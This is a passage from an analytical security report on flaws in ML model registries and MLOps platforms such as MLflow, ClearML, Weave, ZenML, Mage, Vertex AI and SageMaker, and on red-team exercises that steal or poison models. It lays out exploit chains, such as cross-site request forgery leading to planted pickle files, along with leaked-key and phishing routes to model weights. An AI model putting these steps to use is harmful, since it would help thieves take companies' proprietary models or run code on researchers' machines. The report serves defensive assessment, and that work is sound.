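CVE-2026-2635, the default-password flaw from the previous section, takes the least skill to exploit. Under proxied access, anyone who finds a server where that password still works can download every checkpoint in the tracker without using another flaw. According to GitLab's entry, an attacker can also run code with the administrator's permissions. Other password problems have been narrower. In version 2.18, for example, an administrator could create an account with no password. MLflow stopped allowing this in 2.19.0.

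In CVE-2026-2652, MLflow's login didn't protect every part of the server. MLflow answers some requests through a Python framework called FastAPI. In version 3.9.0 and earlier, the login check for those requests covered only the gateway, a feature that forwards requests to language models. Even with login turned on, anyone who could connect to the server could use the service that runs background jobs or send in traces without logging in. *MLflow < 3.10.0*, another Pentest-Tools entry, gives the publication date as 15 May 2026 and lists versions before 3.10.0 as affected.

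CVE-2026-0545 concerns the same unprotected job service. *MLflow Job API* dates the CVE's publication to 3 April 2026, six weeks earlier. GitLab's two entries overlap so much that they seem to describe largely one mistake, though the later entry adds the trace service. Counting them separately would exaggerate how often MLflow's login protection failed.

According to the more specific entry for CVE-2026-0545, the administrator must have enabled job execution and approved at least one function for jobs to run. An outsider could then submit jobs, read their results and cancel them without logging in. Whether this led to code execution depended on the approved functions, since one that could start programs or open files would give an attacker much more than one that only calculated statistics. Neither flaw gave outsiders a general way to download checkpoints, but a powerful enough job could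 have given them the server's service identity.

Two other flaws let someone with an ordinary account read files that they had no permission to see. Corgea's *MLflow is vulnerable to an authorization bypass affecting the AJAX endpoint* describes one of them, CVE-2026-33866, which affected versions up to 3.10.1. As with the traces, one of the server's download routes didn't check the user's permissions, so a user without access to an experiment could retrieve its saved models.

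Its CVSS score is 4.3, the lowest of any file-access flaw here apart from CVE-2023-1176, partly because the attacker needs an account and can't change anything. But under proxied access, the flaw lets that attacker get the checkpoint itself without first finding a cloud key. A company that gives accounts to contractors, or that has had one user's password leak, could be at greater risk from it than from a flaw with twice the score.

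CVE-2026-69148 was a missing permission check in MLflow's model registry. A user who creates a model version can give its source address and name the training run it came from. According to *CVE-2026-69148*, published by the security-testing company SecureLayer7, MLflow checked that the source was inside that run's artifact folder, but not that the user had permission to read the run. A user could therefore create a model version that pointed to a colleague's private run and read the run's files through it.

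The path check worked correctly here. The source was in a real artifact folder and contained nothing suspicious, so a better check for path traversal would have made no difference. MLflow needed to verify that the folder belonged to the named run and that this user was allowed to open that run.

### From a flaw in the code to stolen weights

An audit shows that a particular version of MLflow has a flaw, and often that a researcher exploited it on a test server. For CVE-2023-1177, a February 2025 assessment reproduced by OpenCVE lists the exploitation status as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration was public but the assessors had no confirmed attack to record. The same assessment rates the technical impact as "partial", which fits a file-read flaw better than the score of 9.8 does.

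A company can lose weights this way only if it also runs an affected version on a server the attacker can reach, and the flaw gives access to the weights. Suppose the company with the 140-gigabyte checkpoint ran MLflow 3.9.0 with no login on a server open to the internet. If it had logged the checkpoint to MLflow under proxied access, an outsider could download it without exploiting any flaw. CVE-2026-2614 would matter more if the company kept the checkpoint in a separate bucket and had left a key to that bucket on the server. If the server had no key and no permission to read the bucket, the outsider would get nothing from the bucket.

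If a company required a login with a strong password, an outsider would probably have to log in before using CVE-2026-2614, but a contractor with a restricted account could use CVE-2026-33866 to download the checkpoint directly. The most dangerous flaw can therefore differ between two companies that run the same version.

The list of affected versions can also be wrong. For CVE-2024-1483, Pentest-Tools titles its entry *Mlflow < 2.9.2*, which implies that version 2.9.2 is safe, but GitLab describes the flaw as existing in that version. An administrator who relied on the Pentest-Tools title could have stopped upgrading one release too early. The audits also don't count the servers running each version, so they can't show how many companies were exposed on the day a flaw became public.

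CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used. Pentest-Tools marks CVE-2024-1483, CVE-2026-116690, CVE-2026-2652 and CVE-2026-0545 as absent from it. *MLflow Webhook SSRF* marks CVE-2026-64849, which makes the server send requests on an attacker's behalf, as present. Absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody has used the file-read flaws, because a victim would first have to notice the attack. An attacker using CVE-2026-2614 would appear to be registering a model and downloading its files, as researchers do every day. SentinelOne therefore recommends that companies measure how often this normally happens on their servers and investigate sudden changes.

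## Code audits of ClearML, Weights & Biases and other platforms

Most of MLflow's path flaws let an attacker make the server open files it should keep private. Audits of other platforms have found the same mistake, along with flaws that let an attacker change something in the tracker and wait for a colleague's computer to load it. In 2024, the security companies HiddenLayer and JFrog published broad audits, HiddenLayer of ClearML and JFrog of 15 machine-learning projects, including one by Weights & Biases (W&B).

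### Six flaws in ClearML

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) describes six flaws in the open-source and enterprise versions of ClearML. Two are in the client, the Python package that researchers install on their own machines. The other four are in separate parts of the server: the file server, the API server, the web server and the database that holds user accounts.

| Flaw | Where | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in |
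|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-24590 | Client | To upload an artifact that a user then loads | Code execution on the user's machine | Client 1.14.3 |
| CVE-2024-24591 | Client | To add or change a dataset that a user then downloads | A file written anywhere on the user's machine | Client 1.14.2 |
| CVE-2024-24592 | File server | A network connection and the file's address | Reading, changing and deleting files | Server 1.16.0 |
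| CVE-2024-24593 | API server | A logged-in user who visits a malicious web page | The ability to act as that user | Server 1.14.2 |
| CVE-2024-24594 | Web server | To log a sample that a user then views | A script running in the user's browser | Not listed |
| CVE-2024-24595 | Database | Access to the server itself | All users' email addresses and passwords | Not listed |

The first flaw exists because ClearML's client stores some artifacts as pickle files, which can run code when someone loads them. An attacker could upload an artifact with hidden code, which would run on the machine of anyone who opened it through the client. GCVE's *CVE-2024-24590* (2024), an entry in a public flaw database, lists two severity scores. HiddenLayer scored the flaw 8.0, assuming that the attacker needs an account to upload. The US government's catalogue lists it at 8.8, on the assumption that no account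 is needed. Either score can be right, because a self-hosted ClearML server has no login until an administrator adds one.

The second flaw is a path traversal in the client. A ClearML dataset can contain links to files stored elsewhere, along with the location where the client should save each one. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-24591 Detail*, client versions 1.4.0 to 1.14.1 let a malicious dataset write files to any location on the user's machine. HiddenLayer adds that a link could point to a file on that machine, so the client might copy a private file into a folder that outsiders can read. An attacker could in principle expose a checkpoint this way without running any code, but only if the user's machine had such a folder.

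### What the open file server exposed

ClearML's file server answered every request without checking who sent it, but an outsider who knew only the server's address still couldn't download every checkpoint on it. According to HiddenLayer, ClearML keeps each task's files in a folder whose name includes a long random ID. Attackers could look up the IDs of tasks they could see in the web interface, but they had no way to get the IDs of other people's private tasks.

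Anyone who had the file's address could open it without a password. A user who had set up a web login noticed this and asked about it in *Security Issue*, a thread on ClearML's help forum. People usually guard addresses less carefully than passwords, and may paste them into chats or notebooks.

An intruder could get the IDs from the interface on a server without a web login. HiddenLayer searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and got 179 results for ClearML. Of the servers it could reach, 19% had no login, and some others let anyone register an account. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many servers it reached, but it can't be more than 179, so at most 34 had no login. Intruders on those servers could already open models through the ordinary interface, so the file server flaw gave them little more to read.

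The flaw also let anyone with a file's address overwrite the file, even if ClearML would have allowed them only to view it. The web interface still showed the original size and checksum, so a colleague who looked up the artifact there would see no sign of the change. To exploit the two client flaws HiddenLayer reported, an attacker had to persuade someone to open a new, unfamiliar artifact. HiddenLayer used the overwriting flaw to get around this limit, because an attacker could instead replace an artifact that the team already used.

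The number of checkpoints on the file server would have varied between teams. HiddenLayer describes the server as the default place for artifacts and models, but weights stay on the training machine by default, and some teams sent theirs to a cloud bucket.

### How the ClearML flaws combined

HiddenLayer combined several of the flaws into an attack to show that an outsider could get around not having the IDs. The attack began with CVE-2024-24593, a cross-site request forgery flaw. ClearML's API server accepted requests from a logged-in user's browser without checking which website had triggered them. A malicious web page could therefore make a logged-in visitor's browser send a request inviting the attacker to the visitor's workspace, the area where a team keeps its projects. HiddenLayer suggested that an attacker might disguise the page as an article with tips for ClearML users.

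Inside the workspace, the attacker could see the team's tasks and task IDs and could reach any checkpoints the team kept on the file server. An attacker who wanted only those checkpoints would have needed no further steps.

ClearML lets users log samples, such as images, for colleagues to view. CVE-2024-24594 let an attacker log a web page containing a script instead. When a colleague viewed the sample, the script ran in their browser and could add the attacker to more workspaces. The attacker had to trick only one person, because the others would be opening a page inside a tool they trusted. The attacker could then plant a malicious pickle in a project. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, the pickle's code only reported which user had opened it, on which device and when.

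This last step matters most for a team that stores its checkpoints in a bucket, because researchers' laptops then have credentials for the bucket that code running on the laptop can use. ClearML recommended bucket storage as safer than its old file server. Bucket storage would have protected the weights from someone with a leaked address, but not from someone who ran code on a laptop with a bucket key.

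The attack required one user to open the malicious page while logged in to ClearML and another to load the planted artifact. HiddenLayer showed that the flaws can be exploited together, but did not show how often a real team would make both mistakes.

The sixth flaw, which HiddenLayer didn't need for this attack, was that the open-source server's database stored passwords in plain text, so an attacker who broke into the server could collect every user's email address and password, as GCVE's *CVE-2024-24595* (2024) records. A standard installation doesn't open the database to the outside network, so the flaw would mostly help someone who already controlled the server get into other systems where people had reused their passwords.

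### What ClearML fixed

HiddenLayer thanked ClearML for working with it to resolve the six issues "well within the 90-day window" that researchers customarily give a company before they publish. It reports no dispute over any of them. The fixes did not all come out at the same time.

ClearML's *Version 1.14* release notes list a fix for the dataset flaw in client version 1.14.2 and a "hash check" for pickle files in version 1.14.3. Comparing a file's hash, a kind of checksum, with the recorded one should reveal whether someone has swapped the file on the file server. The check would probably do less against attackers who upload a malicious artifact as their own, because the recorded hash would match the malicious file.

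The notes contain only a likely measure against the request forgery, a change in server version 1.14.1 to a default cookie setting that limits when other websites can use a person's login. However, MITRE's *CVE-2024-24593* (2024), the flaw's official record, lists every version before 1.14.2 as affected, so an administrator who follows the record needs 1.14.2. The notes contain nothing about the script flaw or the plain-text passwords. The security company Vumetric lists the script flaw as affecting all versions of the web server.

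ClearML took longer to fix the file server, adding a login check in version 1.16.0. Tenable's *ClearML < 1.16.0 Unauthenticated File Access* (2025), an entry for a security scanner, treats that version as the fix, while GCVE's *CVE-2024-24592* (2024) lists all versions as affected. Someone who read only the GCVE entry might conclude that upgrading was pointless. ClearML lets administrators turn the new check off, and a server with it off would still pass Tenable's scan, which relies on the version number that the server reports.

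Later audits found similar flaws. Edwin Molenaar reported two through Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, and ClearML has patched both. One let a user with an account upload a dataset containing a script, which would then run in a colleague's browser (Cisco Talos' *Talos Vulnerability Report*). The other involved vaults, where administrators can store settings for groups of users. Cisco Talos' *TALOS-2024-2112* explains that when an administrator disabled a vault, the web interface hid it but the API still returned its contents. Users could therefore keep copying any storage key in the vault after the administrator thought their access had ended. GitLab also lists CVE-2025-8917, a path traversal flaw in the client that ClearML fixed in version 2.0.2.

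### Weave and the administrator's key

JFrog's audit covered more projects in less depth. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) reports 22 flaws in 15 projects, found over a few months. The flaw most relevant to stored models is CVE-2024-7340, in Weave, a W&B toolkit for tracking and evaluating applications built on language models.

Weave's server was meant to let users fetch files from only one folder. It checked that the requested path passed through that folder, but didn't first work out where the path ended. A user could start in the permitted folder, climb out of it with "..", and read files anywhere on the server's disk. Many of MLflow's path flaws come from the same basic mistake. Unlike those flaws, this one required an account on the server, but an account with few permissions was enough.

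JFrog then looked for a file that would give the low-level user more access. When Weave runs as part of W&B Server, the version of W&B that customers host themselves, the disk can contain a database file with users' API keys in plain text. If one was an administrator's and still worked, the user could copy it and become an administrator.

Administrator access is more useful than a bucket key to someone after the weights. W&B signs a download link for any user with permission to see a model, and an administrator should be able to see most of what the server holds, or grant themselves access to it. The intruder wouldn't need to know which bucket the company used, and keeping cloud keys off the server's disk wouldn't stop the attack. The attack would fail if the company kept its database on a separate machine, because the file with the keys wouldn't be on the disk that Weave could read.

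JFrog showed this escalation only for W&B Server. It did not claim to have read files or taken keys from the shared cloud service that W&B runs for most customers, whose machines and database may be arranged differently. W&B fixed the flaw in Weave 0.50.8. W&B maintains its own cloud, but companies that host the software themselves had to install the update.

### ZenML Cloud and Mage

JFrog found the same kind of weakness in a hosted service, ZenML Cloud. ZenML is a tool for building pipelines, which are automated sequences of steps that prepare data and then train and test a model. It also tracks the resulting models. In the cloud version, each customer has an organisation with one or more ZenML servers, and can define roles that set its members' permissions.

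ZenML didn't check that the server named in a new role belonged to the organisation creating it. An outside consultant with view-only access to a company's server could create a role in their own organisation that granted administrator rights over that server, then assign the role to themselves. Each part of the request was valid by itself, and the request contained no suspicious file path to detect.

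The new administrator could read the company's stored models and its secret store, where ZenML keeps passwords and keys. JFrog points out that these may include the credentials for the company's artifact storage. A copied storage key would keep working after ZenML repaired its permission checks, until the company replaced the key. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly after JFrog reported it. The flaw has no CVE number because it was in a cloud service.

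JFrog also found four flaws in Mage, another pipeline tool. Three of them let view-only users read text files on the server. JFrog notes that one of the three can't return binary files, so it couldn't expose most checkpoints, but it could expose a cloud key in a configuration file. The fourth flaw could give deleted users more access than they had before. Mage's web interface includes a terminal for running commands on the server, and the code checked a user's role only if it could find the user. A deleted user's login token, which lasts 30 days by default, therefore opened the terminal with full control of the machine. A departing contractor whose account had been deleted could have used it to copy every checkpoint on the server.

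JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), based on a talk at the Black Hat security conference, examines six open-source platforms. By default, three of them (Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow) let anyone who could connect over the network run code by submitting a pipeline, without exploiting a flaw. The developers expect companies to keep these tools on a trusted network or put their own login in front. JFrog considers that unrealistic, since many teams install a platform on the office network and assume it will control access itself.

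### How changing one model can expose others

Several of these flaws let an attacker change models but not read the valuable ones. Write access can still help the attacker obtain those models' weights, because the people and programs that load a changed model often have more permissions than the attacker.

Suppose a contractor at the company with the 140-gigabyte checkpoint cannot read it but can overwrite a small test model on the same MLflow server. The contractor replaces the test model with one that contains hidden code. When a researcher loads it, the code runs with the researcher's permissions, finds the researcher's MLflow password in an environment variable and downloads the large checkpoint. The second part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) shows registry credentials stored in environment variables and says they are very likely to be present on machines that load models.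 An automated deployment job would be a more useful target than a researcher's laptop because it may have access to every production model.

JFrog's conference talk describes a scenario in which an attacker who controls a registry puts hidden code in all its models, and could then steal credentials from every machine that loads one. The talk doesn't describe a case in which this happened. The attack works only if someone loads a changed model in a way that allows code to run, on a machine with useful permissions.

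MLflow has had flaws that allow the first two steps. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes a missing permission check in the feature that splits large uploads into parts. Under proxied access, a user with an ordinary account could overwrite other users' artifacts. MLflow built this feature for big files, so the flaw affected the part of the server most likely to handle checkpoints. OSV scores the flaw 9.0 and warns of code execution when someone loads a changed model. The entry lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version but 3.10.1 as the last affected one, so a cautious administrator would install a version later than 3.10.1.

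An attacker may not need a pickle file to get code to run. MLflow saves a model as a folder, with a configuration file that specifies the Python code for loading it. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2026) found that one of MLflow's main loading functions runs any code specified in this file, including code an attacker has added to the folder. A team could store its weights as safetensors and still run the attacker's code if it loaded the model through this function. HiddenLayer scored the flaw, CVE-2026-79721, at 8.6. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) lists every version from 0.0.1 onwards as affected and gives no fixed version. The danger would be hard to remove completely, because the function is partly meant to let users package a model with its own code.

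MLflow has a setting that blocks pickle files from loading. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* reports that the setting didn't work for one model type until version 3.15.0. Because the setting targets pickle, it also may not stop the attack that HiddenLayer described, which uses ordinary Python files. SecureLayer7 also advises companies that can't upgrade to restrict who can write to the artifact store. That would work against both kinds of attack if the server enforced the restriction, which it failed to do in CVE-2026-2651.

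Files other than models can also carry code to a researcher's machine. JFrog found one such flaw, CVE-2024-27132, in MLflow recipes, a feature for describing a series of training steps in a configuration file. When a recipe failed, MLflow displayed the error as a web page without removing scripts from it. If a researcher ran a doctored recipe in JupyterLab, a popular program for working with notebooks, such a script could create and run Python code. A full recipe also includes Python files, so anyone who runs a stranger's full recipe is running the stranger's code even without the flaw. The flaw mattered where an attacker could change only the configuration file, for example while it crossed an insecure network.

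A newer flaw, CVE-2026-116692, involves third-party scorers, the outside components MLflow uses to rate the output of AI applications. The Pentest-Tools entry *MLflow < 3.17.0* classifies it as remote code execution through the loading of untrusted data, with a publication date of 27 October 2026. The entry doesn't specify which machine runs the code. An attacker would get the service identity if it runs on the tracking server, or whatever credentials the researcher keeps there if it runs on a researcher's machine.

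On servers that run models for customers, an attacker may be able to copy models without stealing credentials. JFrog tested two tools used on such servers, KServe and Seldon Core, by uploading a malicious model to each. KServe ran each model in its own container, and JFrog's code couldn't reach the other models without a further flaw that would let it break out. Seldon Core ran all the models in one container, so anyone with permission to upload a model could use it to read the others' files and send them to an outside server.

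Using only safe formats prevents many of these attacks, but JFrog warns users never to load an untrusted model, even as safetensors. Its evidence for including safetensors is thin, because neither of its two examples is a flaw in that format. In one, a PyTorch model could overwrite files despite a loading option meant to be safe. In the other, a library called MLeap unpacked TensorFlow archives without checking the paths inside. The examples support a narrower point, that a format's safety depends on the software that opens it.

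### Comparing MLflow with Jenkins

JFrog reported in November 2024 that MLflow had 15 critical CVEs in two years, while Jenkins had two. It chose Jenkins, which automates the building and testing of software, as a mature project in a similar category. A few months earlier, the company had counted 38 MLflow CVEs rated critical or high over two years. JFrog's explanation was that open-source machine-learning platforms are young, the oldest being about five years old, and that AI experts are usually not security experts.

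The difference is large, but the reason may be that more people were looking at MLflow. Huntr's bounties cover AI software, which doesn't include Jenkins, and JFrog didn't adjust its figures for how many people examined each project or for how long. JFrog's own audit can't show whether this explains the difference, because all 15 of its projects were in machine learning, with no ordinary software for comparison.

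JFrog's point about age is plausible, since Jenkins' developers have had much longer to find and remove their worst mistakes. If age were the main cause, MLflow's flaws should become rarer as the project gets older. Serious ones were still appearing in 2026, as JFrog predicted, but the bounties had also continued, so this doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. A project's age is also only a rough measure of its code's age, since several of the 2026 flaws were in features that MLflow added long after its first release, such as prompts, background jobs and scorers.

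Inconsistent severity scores further weaken the comparison. JFrog cites CVE-2023-1177 as an example of a critical MLflow flaw that let outsiders run code, although the advisory describes only reading files. Most of the later file-read flaws were rated high instead of critical, so they wouldn't count towards the 15. ClearML's scores vary too. Vumetric gives the 2024 flaw that ran scripts in a colleague's browser a score of 5.4, while Cisco Talos gave a later flaw with a similar effect 9.0. Loose scoring also affects Jenkins, so it distorts the comparison only if assessors treat MLflow and Jenkins differently. But Jenkins has only two critical flaws in the comparison, so changing a few scores would alter the ratio a great deal.

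The number of CVEs also depends on how researchers divide up a problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1660* (2026) concerns PyTorch models that run code when MLflow loads them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1644* (2026) has almost the same text about LightGBM models, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1636* (2026) about scikit-learn models. If JFrog's count of 38 included all nine similar entries in GitLab's list for 2024, those entries made up almost a quarter of the count. They can't account for the 15 critical flaws, because the ones OSV lists score 8.8, just below the critical range.

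JFrog and HiddenLayer disagree on whether a library should get a CVE for running code from a pickle file. JFrog argues that it shouldn't, since everyone should know that the format allows this and there is nothing to fix. HiddenLayer assigned one to ClearML for loading pickled artifacts, and ClearML responded with the hash check. By JFrog's standard, some of the MLflow flaws in its own larger count may not belong there.

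Other omissions make machine-learning platforms look safer than they are. A count of published CVEs leaves out the ZenML Cloud flaw and, according to JFrog, most cases in which a platform lets anyone on the network run code by default. Either could give an intruder more access than many of the flaws the count includes.

Some of the gap between 15 and two probably reflects a real difference in security, since several of MLflow's mistakes were basic and often came back. But the ratio doesn't measure how much less secure MLflow is. A fairer test would have the same researchers spend equal time on both projects, then group their findings by cause and by what an attacker could reach.

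HiddenLayer and JFrog both had a commercial interest in the results. HiddenLayer (2024) advertises a security platform that it says protects models from theft, among other attacks. JFrog ended its account of the conference talk with an invitation to book a demonstration of its platform, which stores models and scans them for malicious code. JFrog therefore competes with the registries it audited. These interests could influence which comparisons the firms choose and how alarming their scenarios are. They give less reason to doubt that the individual flaws were real, because ClearML, W&B and ZenML all changed their software in response.

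## Red-team exercises: taking models with valid credentials

An intruder with a researcher's login can often copy a company's models without exploiting flaws like those in the previous two sections. X-Force Red, the IBM team that runs red-team exercises (staged attacks) for clients, published two studies in 2025 that include stealing models from registries. The January study covers Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML), BigML and Google's Vertex AI, and the June study adds MLflow and Amazon SageMaker.

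Both studies focus on what an intruder can do once they have someone's credentials. Hawkins, who worked on both, lists the places where intruders find them, including shared folders, internal wikis, employees' computers, public code and old data breaches. He gives no figures for how often companies leave credentials there.

### Stolen tokens for Azure ML and Vertex AI

*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, the January study by Hawkins and Thompson, gives an example attack on each of the three platforms it covers.

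The Azure ML attack begins with device code phishing. The attacker persuades a data scientist to type a code into Microsoft's genuine login page. This logs in the attacker's device and gives the attacker a temporary access token. Azure ML treats requests with this token as the data scientist's, so the attacker can download any model the data scientist can.

The Vertex AI attack takes more steps. An employee falls for a phishing message and runs a program that lets the attacker control the computer remotely. From that computer, the attacker gains higher privileges in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on many company networks, and uses them to get into a machine-learning engineer's workstation. The engineer uses Google's command-line software, so the attacker can copy access tokens from the workstation. With a token, the attacker exports models from the Vertex AI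 registry to a storage bucket and downloads them.

Hawkins and Thompson don't list the minimum permissions for either attack, but their account implies that the Vertex AI token must allow both exporting the model and writing to a bucket. In both attacks, the attacker gets only the models that the token's owner could already access.

Access tokens usually expire after about an hour, which is still long enough to copy the 140-gigabyte checkpoint from the earlier example.

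In the BigML attack, the attacker finds an API key in a public code repository and uses it to download the company's private training datasets instead of a model. BigML's keys have no expiry date, so a key published years ago may still work. A thief could use the datasets to train a similar model, but would have to pay for the training. Hawkins and Thompson add that an attacker with a stolen key can also extract BigML models and see their internals. Earlier academic work instead imitated the models by querying them and studying the answers.

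### An MLflow password in a notebook

The MLflow attack in the June study also begins with phishing and gaining higher privileges in Active Directory. Hawkins then moves to a data scientist's workstation, takes the person's Azure ML credentials and logs in. There, Hawkins opens a notebook that sends the results of training runs to an MLflow server and contains the MLflow username and password in clear text.

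With that login, the attacker can list the server's registered models, choose one and download all of its files. Hawkins doesn't say which permissions the account needs. With MLflow's default settings, any account would work, because every user can read every registered model. One data scientist's password can therefore expose colleagues' models too.

The company in this scenario used two platforms, and a notebook on one contained a password for the other. Microsoft's login checks protected the notebook, but they did not protect the MLflow server once the attacker had read that password. A company that spent heavily on securing its Azure accounts could still lose its models if it let researchers write passwords into their code.

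This attacker starts with the same access as intruder A in the earlier example. Hawkins's exercise confirms that a single working login can be enough to get the weights, although he doesn't describe how the server was connected to its storage.

### Read-only access to SageMaker

The SageMaker attack works from outside the company's network. The attacker finds an AWS key in one of the company's public GitLab accounts. The key has the permissions in two AWS managed policies, AmazonSageMakerReadOnly and AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess. With these, the attacker lists the models in SageMaker, picks one and downloads its files from Amazon S3.

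Hawkins calls these the minimum privileges for the attack. The SageMaker permission lets the attacker see which models exist and where their files are, and the S3 permission lets the attacker read the files. An attacker with only the S3 permission could still copy the weights, but would have to search the company's buckets to find them.

AWS's ready-made S3 policy covers every bucket in the account, which is far more access than the attack needs. If a company wrote a narrower policy that allowed access to just one model's folder, a thief with that key could still take that model. With the ready-made policy, the thief could also copy checkpoints that nobody had registered.

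Read-only access gives a model no protection against theft, because a thief only needs to read the file. Administrators often treat it as the safe choice for analysts, auditors and monitoring tools because it stops them from breaking anything.

The table compares the four attacks that end in model theft.

| Platform | Starting access | Credential | Permissions needed | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
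| Azure ML | A data scientist who falls for phishing | The data scientist's access token | Not listed | Any model the data scientist can open |
| Vertex AI | An employee who falls for phishing, then an engineer's workstation | The engineer's access token | Not listed | Any model the engineer can open |
| MLflow | Phishing, then a data scientist's workstation and Azure ML account | Username and password in a notebook | Not listed, though any account can read all models by default | Registered models and their files |
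| SageMaker | None inside the company | AWS key in a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 | Registered models and their files |

SageMaker is the most worrying of the four because the attacker has only one leaked key, which can't change any files. In the Vertex AI and MLflow attacks, the intruder already has high privileges on the company's network and could probably steal many other things, so the theft of models isn't surprising.

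### Why the attacks need no software flaw

JFrog describes a model registry as an organisation's single source of truth for its models, where people can easily fetch a specific version. Researchers download models to test them, and automated jobs download them to deploy them. A thief with a researcher's password sends the same requests, so there is no basis for blocking them.

X-Force Red released a tool called MLOKit with the January study and extended it in June to work with all five platforms. It steals models using the functions that each vendor provides for its customers' programs. The steps are similar on every platform: log in, list the models and download one.

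These attacks don't exploit a software flaw, so the vendor has nothing to patch. They get no CVE number or CVSS score, and they don't appear in the counts that JFrog used to compare MLflow with Jenkins. A company could install every update on release day and still lose a model to someone with a stolen password.

The IBM studies show how much a correctly working permission can expose, but they don't show any error in how Azure ML or Vertex AI checked permissions. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, blurs this distinction. It summarises the January study as showing that the platforms are "vulnerable to attacks by adversaries with valid credentials", which is true of any account whose password an attacker knows.

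But vendors have some choice about which models users can download. Vertex AI's console lets users export ordinary models, but Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the export button greyed out for a tuned language model. Customers can use such a model through Google's service without getting a copy of it. A registry could similarly let most researchers run a company's most valuable models but not download them. This would make some work harder, since researchers often need the weights, for instance to continue training.

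### Using the same access to change models

Hawkins also describes model poisoning, in which an attacker changes a model and puts it back. On SageMaker, the attacker needs write access to S3 as well as read-only access to SageMaker. On Azure ML, the attacker uses a phished data scientist's token. In both cases, the attacker replaces a pickle file in a registered model with one that contains hidden code, which runs when someone deploys the model. The attacker then controls the machine that serves the model and may find credentials for other systems on it.

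In two other scenarios, the attacker runs code on SageMaker's training machines. In the first, the attacker uses an access token found in a shared folder to get into the company's code repository and alter a training project. In the second, the attacker uses a leaked AWS key with full administrative rights over SageMaker. Neither scenario ends in model theft, but the attacker may find an MLflow login on a training machine.

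### How much the exercises prove

Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues have carried out the attacks in the June study during paid engagements for clients. These attacks are better evidence than ones tried only on a test server, because they were tested against real companies' staff, habits and mistakes. So passwords in notebooks, for example, are a problem the team has met in practice. Hawkins and Thompson make no such claim in January. They write that an attack "could start" in a particular way, so their examples are better read as demonstrations on realistic set-ups.

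The studies don't show how often such attacks succeed. X-Force Red doesn't say how many clients it tested, how many attempts failed, how long the attacks took or whether the clients noticed. The consultants also chose which scenarios to publish, and an attack that reaches the model makes a better article than one that stops at a locked account. The published scenarios therefore don't show how common it is for clients to leave MLflow passwords in notebooks.

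The companies may not be typical either. Those that pay for a red team probably care more about security than most, so other companies might be easier to attack. But they may also be larger, with more accounts and old notebooks for an attacker to search.

Hawkins and Thompson's claims about real attackers go further than their evidence. They say that threat actors are "pursuing early research and private toolkits" to attack these platforms, but don't name a group or describe a toolkit. They do mention a 2024 attack on an AI framework, which they call the first known in the wild. IBM sells exercises of this kind, so it benefits if companies believe that the threat is close. This is a reason to doubt the forecast, but not the technical steps, which other testers can repeat with the published tool.

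### Notebooks on Azure ML and SageMaker

In the IBM studies, an attacker with a stolen credential gets the same access as its owner. Researchers have also found managed platforms where a flaw or a broad default role gave users more access than their own permissions suggested.

NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes two ways to run code in a company's Azure ML notebooks. One requires excessive permissions on the storage account. The other relied on a flaw in the service, which NetSPI says has since been fixed, and required only the Reader role. The research covers running code rather than stealing models, but in IBM's exercise an Azure ML notebook contained the password to the company's MLflow server. An attacker who can run code in such a notebook may be able to use the password.

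Hawkins and Thompson mention a related flaw, CVE-2023-23382, which Nitesh Surana of Trend Micro found. Azure ML recorded credentials in clear text in some of the file shares and storage attached to its workspaces, so someone who could read that storage might have found a working login without opening a notebook.

Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* covers built-in features that attackers can exploit if a company uses them without thinking through the consequences. For example, an attacker can move from one SageMaker domain to another by creating a notebook. These are mistakes in how customers set up the service, so they are not evidence about Amazon's defaults.

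### ModeLeak and other models in the same project

Most of the published research on managed registries concerns Vertex AI, and its findings depend on how Google splits the service between the customer's project and its own. A customer keeps its buckets and registry in a Google Cloud project. Google runs the customer's training jobs and deployed models in separate "tenant projects", which Google owns but dedicates to that customer. The software in these tenant projects has to read the customer's files, so it runs under service identities that Google creates and manages.

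According to The Hacker News (2024), Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42 disclosed two flaws in this arrangement in November 2024. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* explains that the first let anyone with permission to create a custom training job reach all the project's storage. The job could run the user's own code, and by default its service identity could create buckets and read, write to or delete any of them. A junior researcher with permission to train one small model could have used such a job to copy every checkpoint the company kept in that storage.

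The other flaw let an attacker use one deployed model to steal the rest. Unit 42 hid code in a model, registered the model in a test project and deployed it. The code ran under a service identity whose read-only permissions covered every model deployed from the project. The researchers downloaded the models' container images and then found the model files in storage buckets. JFrog had found a similar lack of separation in Seldon Core, where all the models ran in one container.

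An outsider could have exploited this flaw by publishing a doctored model and waiting for a company to deploy it. An insider who was allowed to deploy models, but not to read other teams' models, could have deployed a doctored model themselves.

The stolen files included adapters for tuned language models, a type of model for which Google's console had disabled export. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that tuning adds to a base model. Unit 42 warns that a thief could use adapters to replicate a company's tuning. But to run one, the thief would also need the base model, which Unit 42 doesn't claim to have taken. Stealing an ordinary model is more serious in this respect because its files are complete.

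Google fixed both flaws, according to Unit 42, which gives no details of the changes. Later research suggests that Google closed these particular routes but kept some of the broad permissions they relied on.

### Model uploads to a stranger's bucket

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit without a stolen credential. Hadad, who also works for Unit 42, found it in the Python package that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The package first copies the model's files to a storage bucket, from which the registry can read them. If the developer didn't name a bucket, the package generated a name from the project's ID and region, then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

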